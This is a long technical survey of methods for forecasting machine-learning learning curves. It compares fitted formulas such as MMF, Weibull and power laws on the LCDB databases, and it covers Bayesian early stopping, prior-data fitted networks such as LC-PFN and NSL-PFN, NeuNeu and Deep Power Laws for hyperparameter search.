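In *LCDB 1.0*, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. Their Learning Curve Database covers 20 classification algorithms on 246 datasets, mostly small enough for a single computer. The algorithms range from decision trees and logistic regression to a simple neural network, all with the default settings of the scikit-learn software library. Training sets start at 16 examples and grow by a factor of about 1.4 at each step. At each size, the group trained every algorithm on 25 different samples and averaged the error rates, which removes much of the noise.

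The group then fitted 15 formulas to the averaged curves and added a last-value baseline, which predicts that the error will stay where it was at the cutoff. The cutoffs were 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the available training data. Forecasts extended to the largest training set, which was 20 times the size of the smallest cutoff and 1.25 times the size of the largest. For each curve, the group ranked the 16 forecasters by squared error, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks.

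One of the strongest competitors was the Weibull curve. In the notation used for MMF, with a starting value a and an asymptote c, it is

loss = c + (a − c) exp(−b x^d)

With d = 1 this is the ordinary exponential. With d below 1 the excess loss falls more slowly than an exponential, but eventually faster than any power law. The slope of log(loss − c) against log x is −bd x^d. If d = 0.3, ten times more data only doubles this slope, so the curve can look like a power law over a moderate range. The earlier example had losses of 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5 at x = 1, 4 and 16. The Weibull curve through these points, with the same starting value of 10.8, has d = 0.33. It predicts a loss of 2.35 at x = 160, between MMF's 2.20 and the exponential's 2.49.

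These are the average ranks that Mohr and colleagues print for nine of the 16 forecasters. The last column ranks the errors on the points used in the fit:

| Forecaster | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | Fitted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 7.27 | 7.14 | 6.77 | 6.12 | 5.16 | 15.58 |
| Pure power law | 9.28 | 9.95 | 10.46 | 10.74 | 11.02 | 11.89 |
| Power law | 7.41 | 7.09 | 7.00 | 7.19 | 7.34 | 7.67 |
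| Exponential, a exp(−bx) + c | 8.23 | 8.57 | 8.98 | 9.30 | 9.48 | 8.60 |
| Exponential, c + (a − c) exp(−bx) | 7.88 | 8.13 | 8.47 | 8.54 | 8.53 | 7.02 |
| Shifted power law | 6.48 | 6.19 | 5.98 | 5.69 | 5.65 | 3.28 |
| MMF | 6.91 | 6.55 | 6.10 | 5.77 | 5.59 | 2.64 |
| Weibull | 7.28 | 6.96 | 6.58 | 6.33 | 6.12 | 3.76 |
| Four-constant exponential | 7.14 | 6.87 | 6.70 | 6.44 | 6.25 | 4.07 |

The last-value baseline is a horizontal line, so it has almost the worst possible rank on the fitted points, but it gives the best forecasts at the 80% cutoff. By then most curves have flattened, so a formula with several constants can only add errors. At the shorter cutoffs, the formulas with four constants generally forecast best.

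The text and the table rank a different one of those four first. In the text, Mohr and colleagues rank MMF as the best forecaster over all experiments, with Weibull second and the last value third. They also say that MMF and Weibull beat the other two four-constant formulas, especially when the fit includes 20% to 80% of the data. In the table, the shifted power law is slightly ahead of MMF except at 80%. The table would match the text exactly if the rows labeled shifted power law, MMF and Weibull were really MMF, Weibull and shifted power law, respectively, so a labeling mistake seems likely. Viering and Loog, who also co-wrote *LCDB 1.0*, report the same order as the text. Either way, MMF is among the best formulas, and any lead it has over its closest rival is small.

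The ranks also depend on how easily a computer finds the constants. The two exponentials in the table are the same formula written in two ways. A perfect search would give them identical ranks, but on the fitted points they are 1.58 places apart. The four-constant exponential likewise describes the same curves as the Weibull formula, except that one of its constants must be positive. Weibull's lead over it therefore can't be evidence for a different kind of tail.

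Mohr and colleagues started each search from five random points and warn that fitting problems may have affected the results. In a short summary with the same title, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2022) add that they discarded 2% of the fits as unusable.

Short curves also cause problems for formulas with more constants. If a dataset has 1,000 training examples, the 5% cutoff leaves four points, at sizes 16, 23, 32 and 45. MMF has four constants, so it can often pass through all four points, leaving no extra points to average out the noise. At this cutoff, Mohr and colleagues found few clear differences between the better formulas. A formula with only two constants, c + a/ln x, had the second-best average rank, 6.82. Its rank worsened to 9.29 at the 80% cutoff, where its shape was too rigid to fit the longer curves.

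An average rank doesn't show how large the errors were. A formula that is usually slightly better but occasionally far off can rank above a more reliable one, even though someone planning expensive data collection may prefer the more reliable formula.

### Curves that get worse with more data

All the formulas in the table assume that the error moves steadily toward its asymptote. Mohr and colleagues concluded that most curves largely behave this way, but they checked for violations only between neighboring points. Yan and colleagues built version 1.1 of the database to check this more thoroughly. It has 265 datasets, 32 learners and four times as many training-set sizes.

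For each curve, Yan and colleagues searched all pairs of dataset sizes for the largest rise in error and tested whether it was too large to be noise. They tested similarly for convexity, which means that each further example helps less than the one before. They set a strict threshold to allow for the many comparisons. In the final version of the paper, about 15% of curves failed at least one test, up from 14% in the preprint. A less strict correction raised the share to 19%. The same tests found violations in 8.1% of the curves in the older database, where wider gaps between sizes can hide violations.

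The violations take several forms. In peaking, the error rises for a while and then falls again, which happened in 5.0% of curves on a carefully selected set of 72 datasets. In dipping, the error rises and does not recover within the observed range, which happened in 6.1%. In a phase transition, the error stays high and then drops suddenly.

MMF can fit a phase transition, because its curve is S-shaped when d is greater than 1. It can't fit peaking or dipping, because with positive b and d it only moves from a toward c. Yan and colleagues report that the Weibull curve and the shifted power law also fail on peaks and dips. For the shifted power law, the typical squared error was more than ten times larger on curves with a significant rise than on the others, and the results for MMF and Weibull were similar. These errors are for the fitted points, so they show that the formulas can't describe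 such curves, but they don't measure forecast error.

A forecaster can often tell from the learner whether to expect trouble. Only 1.5% of the curves from single decision trees failed a test, as did 1.5% of those from CatBoost, a method that combines many trees. The share was 38% for linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that separates classes with straight boundaries, and 74% for TabNet, a neural network for tables. Yan and colleagues suspect that TabNet's default settings don't suit small datasets.

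Some peaks have known causes that no formula for the learning curve would have revealed. Linear discriminant analysis peaks when the number of training examples is close to the number of features, so a forecaster can predict where the peak will be. Many peaks of the simple neural network occurred because the software divided the data into batches, and at certain training-set sizes the last batch contained only one or a few examples, which disrupted training. These peaks disappeared when Yan and colleagues rescaled the inputs to a common mean and spread.

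### When the last value is enough

*Comparing Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods in different Contexts* (Kielhöfer, 2024), from Leiden University, provides some of the evidence that fitted formulas are often no better than the last value for choosing algorithms. It tested MMF against the last-value baseline on the curves of *LCDB 1.0*. The tests covered many cutoffs and horizons, up to 4,096 training examples, and two tasks. Kielhöfer, Mohr and van Rijn (2024) published the work as *Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods Across Extrapolation Settings*.

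The first task was to predict an algorithm's accuracy. MMF was better than the baseline on average in almost all cases, by up to about 4 percentage points when the observed curve was short. Exceptions occurred among the short curves because some algorithms' accuracy falls at first and rises later, and MMF, fitted only to the fall, predicts a further fall.

In the second task, the forecaster had to pick the better of two algorithms at the horizon, and here the baseline beat MMF at every cutoff. The baseline always chooses the current leader, so it is wrong only if the two curves cross later. Kielhöfer counted how often this happened before 4,096 examples. The counts give these shares of correct choices, among 28,460 comparisons at each cutoff:

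| Last observed size | Curves cross later | Last value | MMF | Similar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34% | 66% | – | 74% |
| 91 | 23% | 77% | 73% | 79% |
| 362 | 15% | 85% | 83% | 84% |
| 2,896 | 4% | 96% | 95% | 93% |

MMF has no entry in the first row, because a single point is not enough to fit it.

To beat the baseline, a method must be right about more than half of the crossings it predicts, because each correct prediction gains one comparison over the baseline and each wrong one loses one. At a cutoff of 362 examples, MMF predicted 4,054 crossings, of which 1,760 happened, so it got 534 more comparisons wrong than the baseline. This happened even though its forecasts of the individual accuracies were better on average, because small errors in two forecasts are enough to reverse the predicted order of two similar algorithms.

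The method in the last column, which Leite and Brazdil introduced in 2005, uses no formula. It finds other datasets on which the same algorithm's curve began similarly, scales those curves to match the new one, and averages their values at the horizon. Kielhöfer used the four closest datasets. The method did best in both tasks when the last observed size was less than about a tenth to a fifth of the horizon. Once more of the curve was available, MMF was slightly better for predicting accuracy, and the last value was slightly better for picking the winner. Kielhöfer saw broadly the same pattern on a separate dataset of simulated particle collisions.

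Choosing the worse algorithm often reduces accuracy only slightly, because curves that cross late tend to end close together. Even at short cutoffs, where the similar-datasets method picked the worse algorithm more than 20% of the time, the average loss of accuracy was below 1.5 percentage points.

Curves that cross early are a bigger problem for anyone who discards algorithms in stages. Yan and colleagues tested successive halving, which repeatedly drops the worst performers and gives the rest more data. With five learners whose curves often cross, the method missed both the best learner and the runner-up in about 80% of cases when it started at 16 examples. Starting at 59 examples worked better. Prior knowledge of the algorithms can also help. Mohr and colleagues found that random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees, often start behind other methods and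 overtake them later.

### Taking the shape from other curves

Other curves can also supply a shape that is then fitted to the new one. Turan, Tax and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Learning Curves*, do this with a semi-parametric method, which combines a few fixed shapes with a flexible correction. The forecast is the sum of

- the average of the 100 database curves that most resemble the observed part of the new curve
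- the main ways in which those 100 curves differ from their average, each multiplied by a weight
- a smooth correction that brings the result closer to the observed points

A penalty keeps the correction small. The method chooses the penalty and smoothness by holding back some of the observed points. Once these are set, the single best solution can be calculated directly, without the random restarts that MMF and Weibull need. The method can also forecast a peak or a dip if similar curves in the database contain one.

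The test used 11,240 curves, each covering every training-set size from 2 to 100. Turan and colleagues generated them from artificial problems, including some designed to produce dips or zigzags. They kept 80% of the curves as the database, gave each method the first 10, 25 or 50 points of the remaining curves, and scored its forecast for size 100. The competing formulas were MMF, Weibull and three versions of a broken power law, whose exponent can change as the training set grows.

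The semi-parametric method had the best average rank of the six in every setting. With 10 observed points, its average rank on classification problems was 2.5, compared with 3.4 for MMF and 3.8 for Weibull. On regression problems, where the model predicts a number, the ranks were 1.1, 3.1 and 2.9. With 50 points, Weibull ranked ahead of MMF on both kinds of problem, so it is unclear which of those two formulas forecasts better. Allowing the broken power law more changes of exponent did not consistently improve it.

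These conditions favored the new method. Turan and colleagues made the curves by varying a few problems and models in regular steps, so the database will usually contain curves similar to the test curve. When they gave the method the least similar curves instead, its average rank on classification problems fell to between 5.7 and 5.8, close to last place. It could do similarly badly on a user's unusual dataset. But the group also left out 9% of the test results because at least one method's fit had diverged. This probably made the formulas look better than they were, since the semi-parametric method can't diverge.

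### Why the studies disagree

The difference between fitting observed points and forecasting later ones may explain why Brumen and others favored the exponential. In *LCDB 1.0*, the better-fitting version of the exponential ranks ahead of the three-constant power law on the fitted points, at 7.02 against 7.67, but the power law ranks ahead in forecasts at every cutoff. Its lead grows from about half a place at 5% to more than one place at 80%. An exponential can therefore describe the observed points better and still flatten too early beyond them.

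Which formula forecasts best also depends on which formulas are compared. The pure power law won Frey and Fisher's comparison but did badly in *LCDB 1.0* because most of its competitors there had an asymptote. Brumen and others tested only formulas with at most three constants, so they could not have found that MMF or a shifted power law does better.

The conflict between Gu and Mohr is harder to resolve, because both studies scored forecasts and both included MMF and the power law with an asymptote. Part of the disagreement may come from how much of the curve was available. In *LCDB 1.0*, MMF ranks 0.5 to 0.9 places ahead of the power law at the 5% cutoff, depending on how the table is read, and about 1.7 places ahead at 80%. Chance may also contribute, since Gu and others had only two learners and eight datasets, so at most 16 combinations, and ran no significance tests. *LCDB 1.0* deserves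 more weight because it is larger, but it had problems with fitting, so a better search could still change the order of the leading formulas.

### What does not carry over to training curves

Mohr and colleagues consider their database not comparable to collections of training curves, and the ranks above are weak evidence about the loss within a single run. Each point on their curves averages 25 separately trained models, whereas the points on a training curve all come from one model, so a disturbance at one step can affect many later ones. Someone with a single small dataset also lacks the benefit of averaging over 25 repeats.

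A training log may also contain thousands of losses before the cutoff, so a fourth constant is less of a problem than it is on a sample-size curve with four to ten points. But the extra points help determine the tail only if they cover enough of the run, and logging the first 5% more densely does not extend that coverage.

The curves in the database also plot error rate, the fraction of answers that are wrong, but a language model's loss can keep improving after its error rate has stopped falling. Linear discriminant analysis shows peaks when the number of examples equals the number of features. These have no direct counterpart in a training run on a fixed dataset, because both numbers stay the same throughout. However, the learning-rate schedule, which none of these formulas includes, can change the shape of the run's loss curve.

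## Mixing eleven formulas, and networks trained on simulated curves

People who train many neural networks can often tell after a few epochs that a run is going badly, and they stop it. In the early 2010s, programs that searched automatically for good settings trained even poor networks to the end. In *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015) made such programs stop poor runs early by forecasting each run's training curve. They combined eleven formulas and expressed the forecast as a probability distribution, so that the programs would stop a run only if it was very unlikely to become the best one.

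### A weighted sum of formulas

The curves plot accuracy on validation data, so they rise toward a ceiling and the formulas are upside-down versions of the ones for loss. The eleven formulas have different names, but some describe the same curves with different constants. Grouped by shape, there are only six kinds:

| Shape | Names in the paper | With unlimited training |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, with or without a shift | pow3, pow4 | reaches a ceiling, with a power-law tail |
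| MMF, with a free start or starting at zero | MMF, Hill3, log power | reaches a ceiling, with a power-law tail |
| Weibull, including the ordinary exponential | Weibull, Janoschek, exp4 | reaches a ceiling faster than any power law |
| c − a/ln x | ilog2 | reaches a ceiling slower than any power law |
| ln(a ln x + b) | log log linear | rises without limit |
| exp(a + b/x + c ln x) | vapor pressure | levels off above zero only if c = 0 |

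The combined curve is a weighted sum of the eleven formulas, and the method treats each measured accuracy as the curve's value plus normally distributed noise. The formulas have 36 constants in total, and the eleven weights and the size of the noise bring the number of unknowns to 48. At the first check on a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, the method had only 60 measurements. Many different sets of constants would fit these about equally well, so choosing the single best fit would make the forecast look far too certain.

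Domhan and colleagues therefore drew many sets of constants from the Bayesian posterior, which combines the fit to the observed points with a prior. Their prior allowed only positive weights and required the curve to be higher at the end of the run than at the start. Without these conditions, many of the sampled curves fell later in training. The prior was otherwise flat, favoring no values of the constants over others.

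They drew the sets by Markov chain Monte Carlo. In the simplest version, the computer starts with one set of constants and proposes a small random change. It always accepts the change if the new set is more probable. Otherwise it accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the two sets' probabilities, for example one time in three if the new set is a third as probable. The computer discards the initial period, after which the chain spends time in each region of possible constants in proportion to that region's probability. Each set the chain visits gives one complete curve, and the spread of these curves is the uncertainty of the forecast.

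This spread includes uncertainty about which formula is right, which fitting a single formula leaves out. The earlier run had losses of 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5 at x = 1, 4 and 16. The power law through these points predicts 2.16 at x = 160, and the exponential predicts 2.49. Every weighted average of the two curves also passes through all three points, so the data don't constrain the weights. If all weights from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the 90% interval for the forecast runs from 2.18 to 2.48.

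Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2014), in *Extrapolating Learning Curves of Deep Neural Networks*, had first tried Bayesian model averaging, which weights each formula's forecast by the probability that the formula is the right one. In practice it often put too much confidence in a single imperfect formula. This can happen because small advantages add up. If one formula's log-likelihood is better by 0.05 per point, 200 points favor it by e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, even if both formulas are wrong. A weighted sum can also produce curves that lie between those of the individual formulas.

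Because the weights are positive, the sum levels off only when all its parts do, so the slowest part determines distant forecasts. For example, a curve with 90% of its weight on an exponential and 10% on a power law eventually levels off as slowly as a power law.

### Deciding when to stop a run

Suppose the best run so far has reached an accuracy of y*. If sampled curve s predicts a final accuracy of f_s with noise σ_s, its probability of beating y* is 1 − Φ((y* − f_s)/σ_s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over S sampled curves gives the probability for the run:

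P(final accuracy ≥ y*) ≈ (1/S) Σ [1 − Φ((y* − f_s)/σ_s)]

For example, suppose the best run's accuracy is 82%, and three sampled curves predict that a new run will reach 78%, 80% and 83%, each with noise of one percentage point. The new run's probabilities of beating the best run are then about 0.00003, 0.02 and 0.84, which average 0.29. The average forecast is only 80.3%, but the run should continue because it would probably beat 82% if the third curve is right.

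The method repeated this calculation every 30 epochs and stopped the run if the probability was 5% or lower. It then gave the search program the average forecast in place of the final result. If the probabilities were calibrated, at most about one in twenty stopped runs would have gone on to beat the best result known at the time. The sampling ran on ordinary processors while the network kept training on a graphics card.

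Domhan and colleagues tested the rule with two search programs, SMAC and TPE, on small images. In one experiment, each search tried 100 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs in ten categories, and trained each network for up to 285 epochs. The rule cut the average search from 40 hours to 18. On handwritten digits, SMAC with the rule reached an error of 1% in about 60% of the time it took without the rule.

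The rule also made searches over small convolutional networks about twice as fast, and the networks they found were no worse. The best network SMAC found had a test error on CIFAR-10 of 17.20% with the rule and 17.47% without it. The largest search, over networks that took 6 to 12 hours each to train, lasted about 8 days on four graphics cards. It found a network with an error of 8.81%, against 9.08% for the best comparable published result. Domhan and colleagues ran this search only once, with the rule, and estimated that it would have taken more than 20 days without it.

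A stopping rule can save time even if its probabilities are wrong. In 2014, the group tested an earlier version with ten formulas on 800 curves. Only about 30% of the final accuracies fell inside the 90% intervals, while 59% fell below them and 11% above. (The paper prints these figures as 0.30%, 0.59% and 0.11%, but they add up to 1, so they must be fractions.) The forecasts were badly overconfident and usually too high. The group attributed this to a prior that only partly captured how much many curves flatten toward the end.

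Domhan and colleagues accepted this bias because an overestimate only lets a poor run continue too long, whereas an underestimate can stop a good one. The bias is more harmful when the same forecasts are used to decide whether to pay for a longer run, since an overestimate could lead someone to buy training that brings no improvement. The 2015 paper reports time saved and final accuracy, but not how often its intervals were right.

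### Replacing the sampling with a network

Sampling is slow. Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, found that the 2015 sampling settings took 54 seconds per forecast, even with a simpler mixture of three formulas. They replaced the sampling with LC-PFN, the network that did best among the curve fitters on Zhao and colleagues' loss curves. It is a prior-data fitted network, which means that it learns only from data simulated from a prior. Its training repeats these steps:

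1. Draw weights, constants and a noise level from the prior, and calculate a complete noisy curve of 100 points.
2. Choose a random cutoff and hide all later points.
3. Have the network predict a hidden point from the visible ones. Its output is a probability for each of 1,000 ranges of accuracy.
4. Calculate the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct range, and adjust the network to reduce this penalty.

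The largest version was trained on ten million simulated curves. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and each observed point on a curve is one item in its input.

This produces a Bayesian forecast for the following reason. If we kept only the simulated curves whose first ten points closely match those of a real run, a histogram of their final accuracies would approximate the posterior forecast for that run. The penalty in step 4 is lowest on average when the network's probabilities match this histogram, so training moves the network toward predicting it directly. The trained network can then forecast a real curve in a single pass, with no fitting or sampling.

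This approach needs a prior from which a computer can draw realistic curves. The 2015 prior was unsuitable because it had no limits, and nearly all of its curves included accuracies below 0 or above 1. Adriaensen and colleagues restricted the weights and accuracies to the range from 0 to 1 and made large noise unlikely. They also kept only three formulas: the power law with an asymptote, the Weibull curve and c − a/ln(x + 1). LC-PFN's prior therefore doesn't include MMF. Adding more formulas didn't significantly improve the predictions, and it made the sampling needed for comparison slower and less stable.

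To forecast loss with LC-PFN, the user must also supply a rough range for the loss. The upper end can be the loss of an untrained network, and the lower end an optimistic guess at the final loss. The software uses this range to convert the loss curve to a rising one between 0 and 1. A narrower range gives more accurate forecasts, so accuracy depends partly on what the user already knows about the asymptote.

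### LC-PFN against sampling

Adriaensen and colleagues first compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated curves. Both used the same prior and should ideally have given identical forecasts, so the comparison shows how well each approximates the correct answer. These are their average log-likelihoods, where higher is better, for different cutoffs:

| Method | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | Seconds per forecast |
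|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, best settings | 1.64 | 1.96 | 2.29 | 2.49 | 103 |
| LC-PFN, small | 1.65 | 2.04 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 0.006 |
| LC-PFN, largest | 1.76 | 2.13 | 2.40 | 2.52 | 0.05 |

At the 10% cutoff, the largest network assigns about 13% more probability density to the true values than sampling does. It took about eight hours to train, but it only has to be trained once.

The main test used 20,000 real curves, 5,000 from each of four collections:

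- LCBench: simple networks on tables of data
- NAS-Bench-201: convolutional networks on images
- Taskset: recurrent networks, which read text one item at a time
- PD1: transformers on text and protein sequences

The first two collections record accuracy and the other two record loss. Adriaensen and colleagues compared LC-PFN with sampling with the new three-formula prior and with the original eleven-formula method. They ranked the methods on each curve by log-likelihood and by squared error, which gave similar results. LC-PFN ranked ahead of sampling with the three-formula prior on three collections. On LCBench the two were about level, with LC-PFN slightly behind at late cutoffs.

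The eleven-formula method was clearly worse on three collections but did best on NAS-Bench-201 at early cutoffs. Many curves there rise slowly, then faster, then slowly again, and LC-PFN's prior contains few such curves. MMF can produce this shape, so dropping it from the prior may have hurt LC-PFN. But the prior also sets different limits on the constants, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

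LC-PFN also helped decide when to stop runs early. Adriaensen and colleagues simulated searches with a budget of 20 full runs, on 53 tasks and in 40 random orders per task. They used the 5% rule but let a run continue if it had a sufficient chance of beating the best result at any later epoch, not just the last. LC-PFN matched the results of full training two to six times faster on 45 tasks. The gain was smaller on five others, and the rule failed on the three NAS-Bench-201 tasks, as did the common rule of stopping after several epochs without improvement. Checking every epoch worked better on average than checking four times per run, and it was practical because all the forecasts for one search took at most about a minute.

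### A student comparison on sample-size curves

Adriaensen and colleagues compared LC-PFN with sampling but not with an ordinary fit of one good formula. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Cazacu made that comparison on the sample-size curves of LCDB 1.1, using the shifted power law, MMF and the Weibull curve, each with four constants. Cazacu retrained LC-PFN on real curves from the database, expanded to 1.5 million by random stretching and compressing. The cutoffs ranged from 10% to 90%, and the main test drew 1,000 curves for each combination of familiar or new datasets with familiar or new learning algorithms.

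The shifted power law had the best average rank, followed by MMF, LC-PFN and Weibull. The differences were modest, and those among the three formulas were not statistically significant. LC-PFN came second at the 10%, 30% and 50% cutoffs but fell behind at later cutoffs. This makes sense because knowledge of typical curves helps most when there are few points, while a formula fitted to the individual curve benefits more from each additional point. In a second test, which grouped curves by shape, LC-PFN came last for every shape and did especially badly on curves that dip.

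The thesis is weak evidence against LC-PFN in general. Its network was small, trained for about one hour, and learned only from curves with exactly 80 points, although the database contains curves of many lengths. Cazacu warns that this restriction limits what the results can show. Puzzlingly, the network ranked last on algorithms and datasets it had trained on, but second on algorithms it had not. The thesis does show that a neural network needs suitable training to beat a four-constant formula, which needs no training.

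*Context-Aware Learning Curve Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* reports that LC-PFNs trained on real curves often overfit. Stopping training early and adding an uninformative input made them more stable. A version that also received the learning algorithm's name and its observed performance on the training data was more accurate and better calibrated on LCDB 1.1.

### More realistic simulated curves

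Li and Zhao (2026), in *Difficulty-Aware Learning Curve Extrapolation*, generated artificial curves that look more like real ones. They used a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise step by step. They trained it mainly on real learning curves, used its output to train a forecasting network, and tested that network on the same four collections as LC-PFN. They also gave the network three numbers calculated from the observed points: the average improvement per epoch, the deviation from a straight line and the size of the fluctuations.

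LC-PFN's average percentage error was 24.4%. The more realistic curves alone reduced it to 20.8%, the three numbers alone to 19.3%, and both together to 18.6%. The larger gain from the three numbers is surprising because they add no information to the observed points, so they would not change a perfect Bayesian forecast. The gain suggests that LC-PFN does not make full use of its input, although Li and Zhao don't test this explanation.

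Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, built a prior for scaling-law curves, which plot error or loss against the number of examples, tokens or parameters. Such curves can bend several times. In double descent, for example, the error falls, rises and falls again. The simulated curves therefore have up to four pieces joined end to end, and some have a rising piece in the middle. For the falling pieces, Lee and colleagues used two formulas. One is a power law that levels off. The other, written with a starting value a and an asymptote c, is

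(loss − c)/(a − loss)^α = b x^(−d)

With α = 0 this is the power law b x^(−d) + c. With α = 1, solving for the loss gives (ab + c x^d)/(b + x^d), which is MMF. Lee and colleagues center their prior for α on 1, so the simulated curves again include MMF. A weakness of MMF is that d controls both the early fall from a and the tail. Varying α fixes this, because the tail keeps exponent d while the early fall grows as x^(d/α).

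The network, called NSL-PFN, trained on 1.6 million simulated curves. Lee and colleagues compared it with fitted formulas, sampling and the released LC-PFN. The error in this table is the root mean squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual values, so 0.03 corresponds to roughly 3%:

| Method | 72 image curves | 44 language curves | 192 language-model curves (ColPret) | 16 double-descent curves |
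|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with asymptote | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.114 |
| Formula above, with free α | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| Broken power law | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| LC-PFN | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| NSL-PFN | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.034 |

The power law's figure for ColPret excludes a few failed fits. NSL-PFN had the lowest average error in all four groups and the best log-likelihood in every group except ColPret, where LC-PFN's was slightly higher (2.804 against 2.794). Within the language group, fitted formulas beat NSL-PFN on machine translation and on five language-model loss curves, which have simple shapes.

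A wider prior can make forecasts of such simple curves less accurate, because a network trained on curves with unusual turns can predict turns where none occur. When Lee and colleagues added rising pieces to the simulated curves, the error on double-descent curves fell from 0.051 to 0.033, but the error on language curves rose from 0.015 to 0.019.

Lee and colleagues also excluded later bends from simulated curves that are falling at the cutoff, because early points give little indication of such bends and allowing for them would make the forecasts vague. The resulting intervals therefore don't account for a new bend in a falling curve. If a curve is rising at the cutoff, the network predicts that it will fall again at some uncertain later point.

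NSL-PFN was better calibrated than LC-PFN in every group. Its mean squared calibration error still ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, and the square root of that error gives a typical gap of 23 to 34 percentage points between the stated and actual frequencies. Some of that gap may come from the small number of points on many curves, but it is too large to assume that a 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time.

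### Learning from real runs without a formula

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting network, NeuNeu, entirely on real runs rather than simulated curves. It predicts a language model's accuracy on individual tests, such as sets of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy curves are less regular than loss curves, and some flatten early or decline. The training data came from 144 public runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Each run included 66 tests, which gave 9,504 accuracy curves in total.

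NeuNeu receives the accuracies observed so far and the amount of compute between them. It also receives the model's probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens of validation text, whereas most methods use only the average loss. It predicts five quantiles, values that the true accuracy should fall below 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the time. For the 90% quantile, training penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the average penalty is lowest when nine in ten outcomes fall below the predicted value.

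Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu on new runs, including models with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture. After the first 20% of each run, NeuNeu predicted accuracy over the remaining 80% with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 points for a logistic formula that converts average loss into accuracy. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the true values, so they were close to calibrated. NeuNeu also picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the formula.

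The logistic formula was given the true later losses, which a real forecaster would not have, but it didn't use the new run's own early accuracies. A version of NeuNeu given only those accuracies achieved about 90% of the reduction in error. The released LC-PFN was also given them but did only about as well as the logistic formula, so training on real language-model runs probably helped NeuNeu too.

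Hu and colleagues did not include the last-value baseline. Their simplest comparison was the average accuracy on each test in the training data, which ignores the new run. It is therefore unclear how much NeuNeu improves on assuming that accuracy will stay where it was at the 20% mark, or on choosing the run that leads at that point.

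## Deep Power Laws: networks that predict the constants of a curve

LC-PFN and the eleven-formula method forecast each run from its own curve alone. Someone tuning a model usually also has many other unfinished runs on the same dataset that differ only in their settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. If a run with a learning rate of 0.01 flattened early, a run at 0.012 will probably flatten early too. *Scaling Laws for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Kadra, Wistuba and colleagues, 2023) introduced Deep Power Laws, a surrogate that uses this similarity to forecast the final result of every run, including runs that have not started. The method then uses these forecasts to choose which run to train next.

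### One network for all runs

A separate power law for each run would need three constants per run, which is a lot to estimate from two or three early points. Deep Power Laws uses a neural network that takes a run's settings h as input and outputs the three constants. The forecast after x epochs is

loss(h, x) = a(h) x^(−b(h)) + c(h)

The logged losses affect the forecast only through training and are not an input to the network. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average absolute difference between the predicted curves and every loss logged so far, in all runs. This average is less sensitive to spikes than the average squared difference. The same network weights produce the constants for every run, so a loss logged in one run also changes the forecasts for runs with similar settings. A run that has not started gets its forecast from its settings alone.

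The network has two layers of 128 units. With seven settings as input, it has about 18,000 weights, yet a search begins with a single logged loss. In each of the first ten rounds, Kadra and colleagues train the network from new random weights for 250 passes through the logged losses. After that, they keep the existing weights and train for 20 more passes after each new loss, restarting from random weights if the fit stops improving for too long.

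### Five networks and their disagreement

With so many weights and so few losses, very different networks can fit the same data. The method therefore uses a deep ensemble of five, each started from different random weights and given the data in a different order. For K networks with forecasts f₁ to f_K, the ensemble's mean and variance are

μ = (1/K) Σ f_i

σ² = (1/K) Σ (f_i − μ)²

Suppose the five networks forecast final losses of 2.14, 2.15, 2.16, 2.17 and 2.18 for run A. The mean is 2.16. The squared deviations add up to 0.001, so the variance is 0.0002 and the standard deviation is 0.014. For run B, they forecast 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, which gives a mean of 2.20 and a standard deviation of 0.14.

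The method treats each forecast as a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation. It then calculates the run's expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the run would beat the lowest loss so far, y*, counting any failure to beat it as zero:

EI = (y* − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (y* − μ)/σ

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. The paper writes the difference as forecast minus best, which suits an accuracy rather than a loss. If the lowest loss so far is 2.17, the expected improvement is 0.012 for run A and 0.043 for run B. The method continues run B, even though B's mean forecast is higher than 2.17, because B has a fair chance of ending far below that.

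The method forecasts the loss at the last planned epoch, but it trains the chosen run for only one more step, usually one epoch. It then adds the new loss to the data, updates the five networks and recalculates the expected improvement of every run. This is the freeze-thaw approach of Swersky and colleagues. A stopped run can resume later if the results of other runs make it look more promising, whereas the 5% rule of Domhan and colleagues stops runs permanently.

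### Errors that all five networks share

The disagreement among the five networks shows how much the forecast depends on their random initialization. It doesn't include the noise in the losses or any error the networks share.

The first omission is a departure from the original recipe. In the deep ensembles of Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, every network outputs both a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i², and training maximizes the log-likelihood of the data. The variance of the combined forecast is then

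σ² = (1/K) Σ σ_i² + (1/K) Σ (μ_i − μ)²

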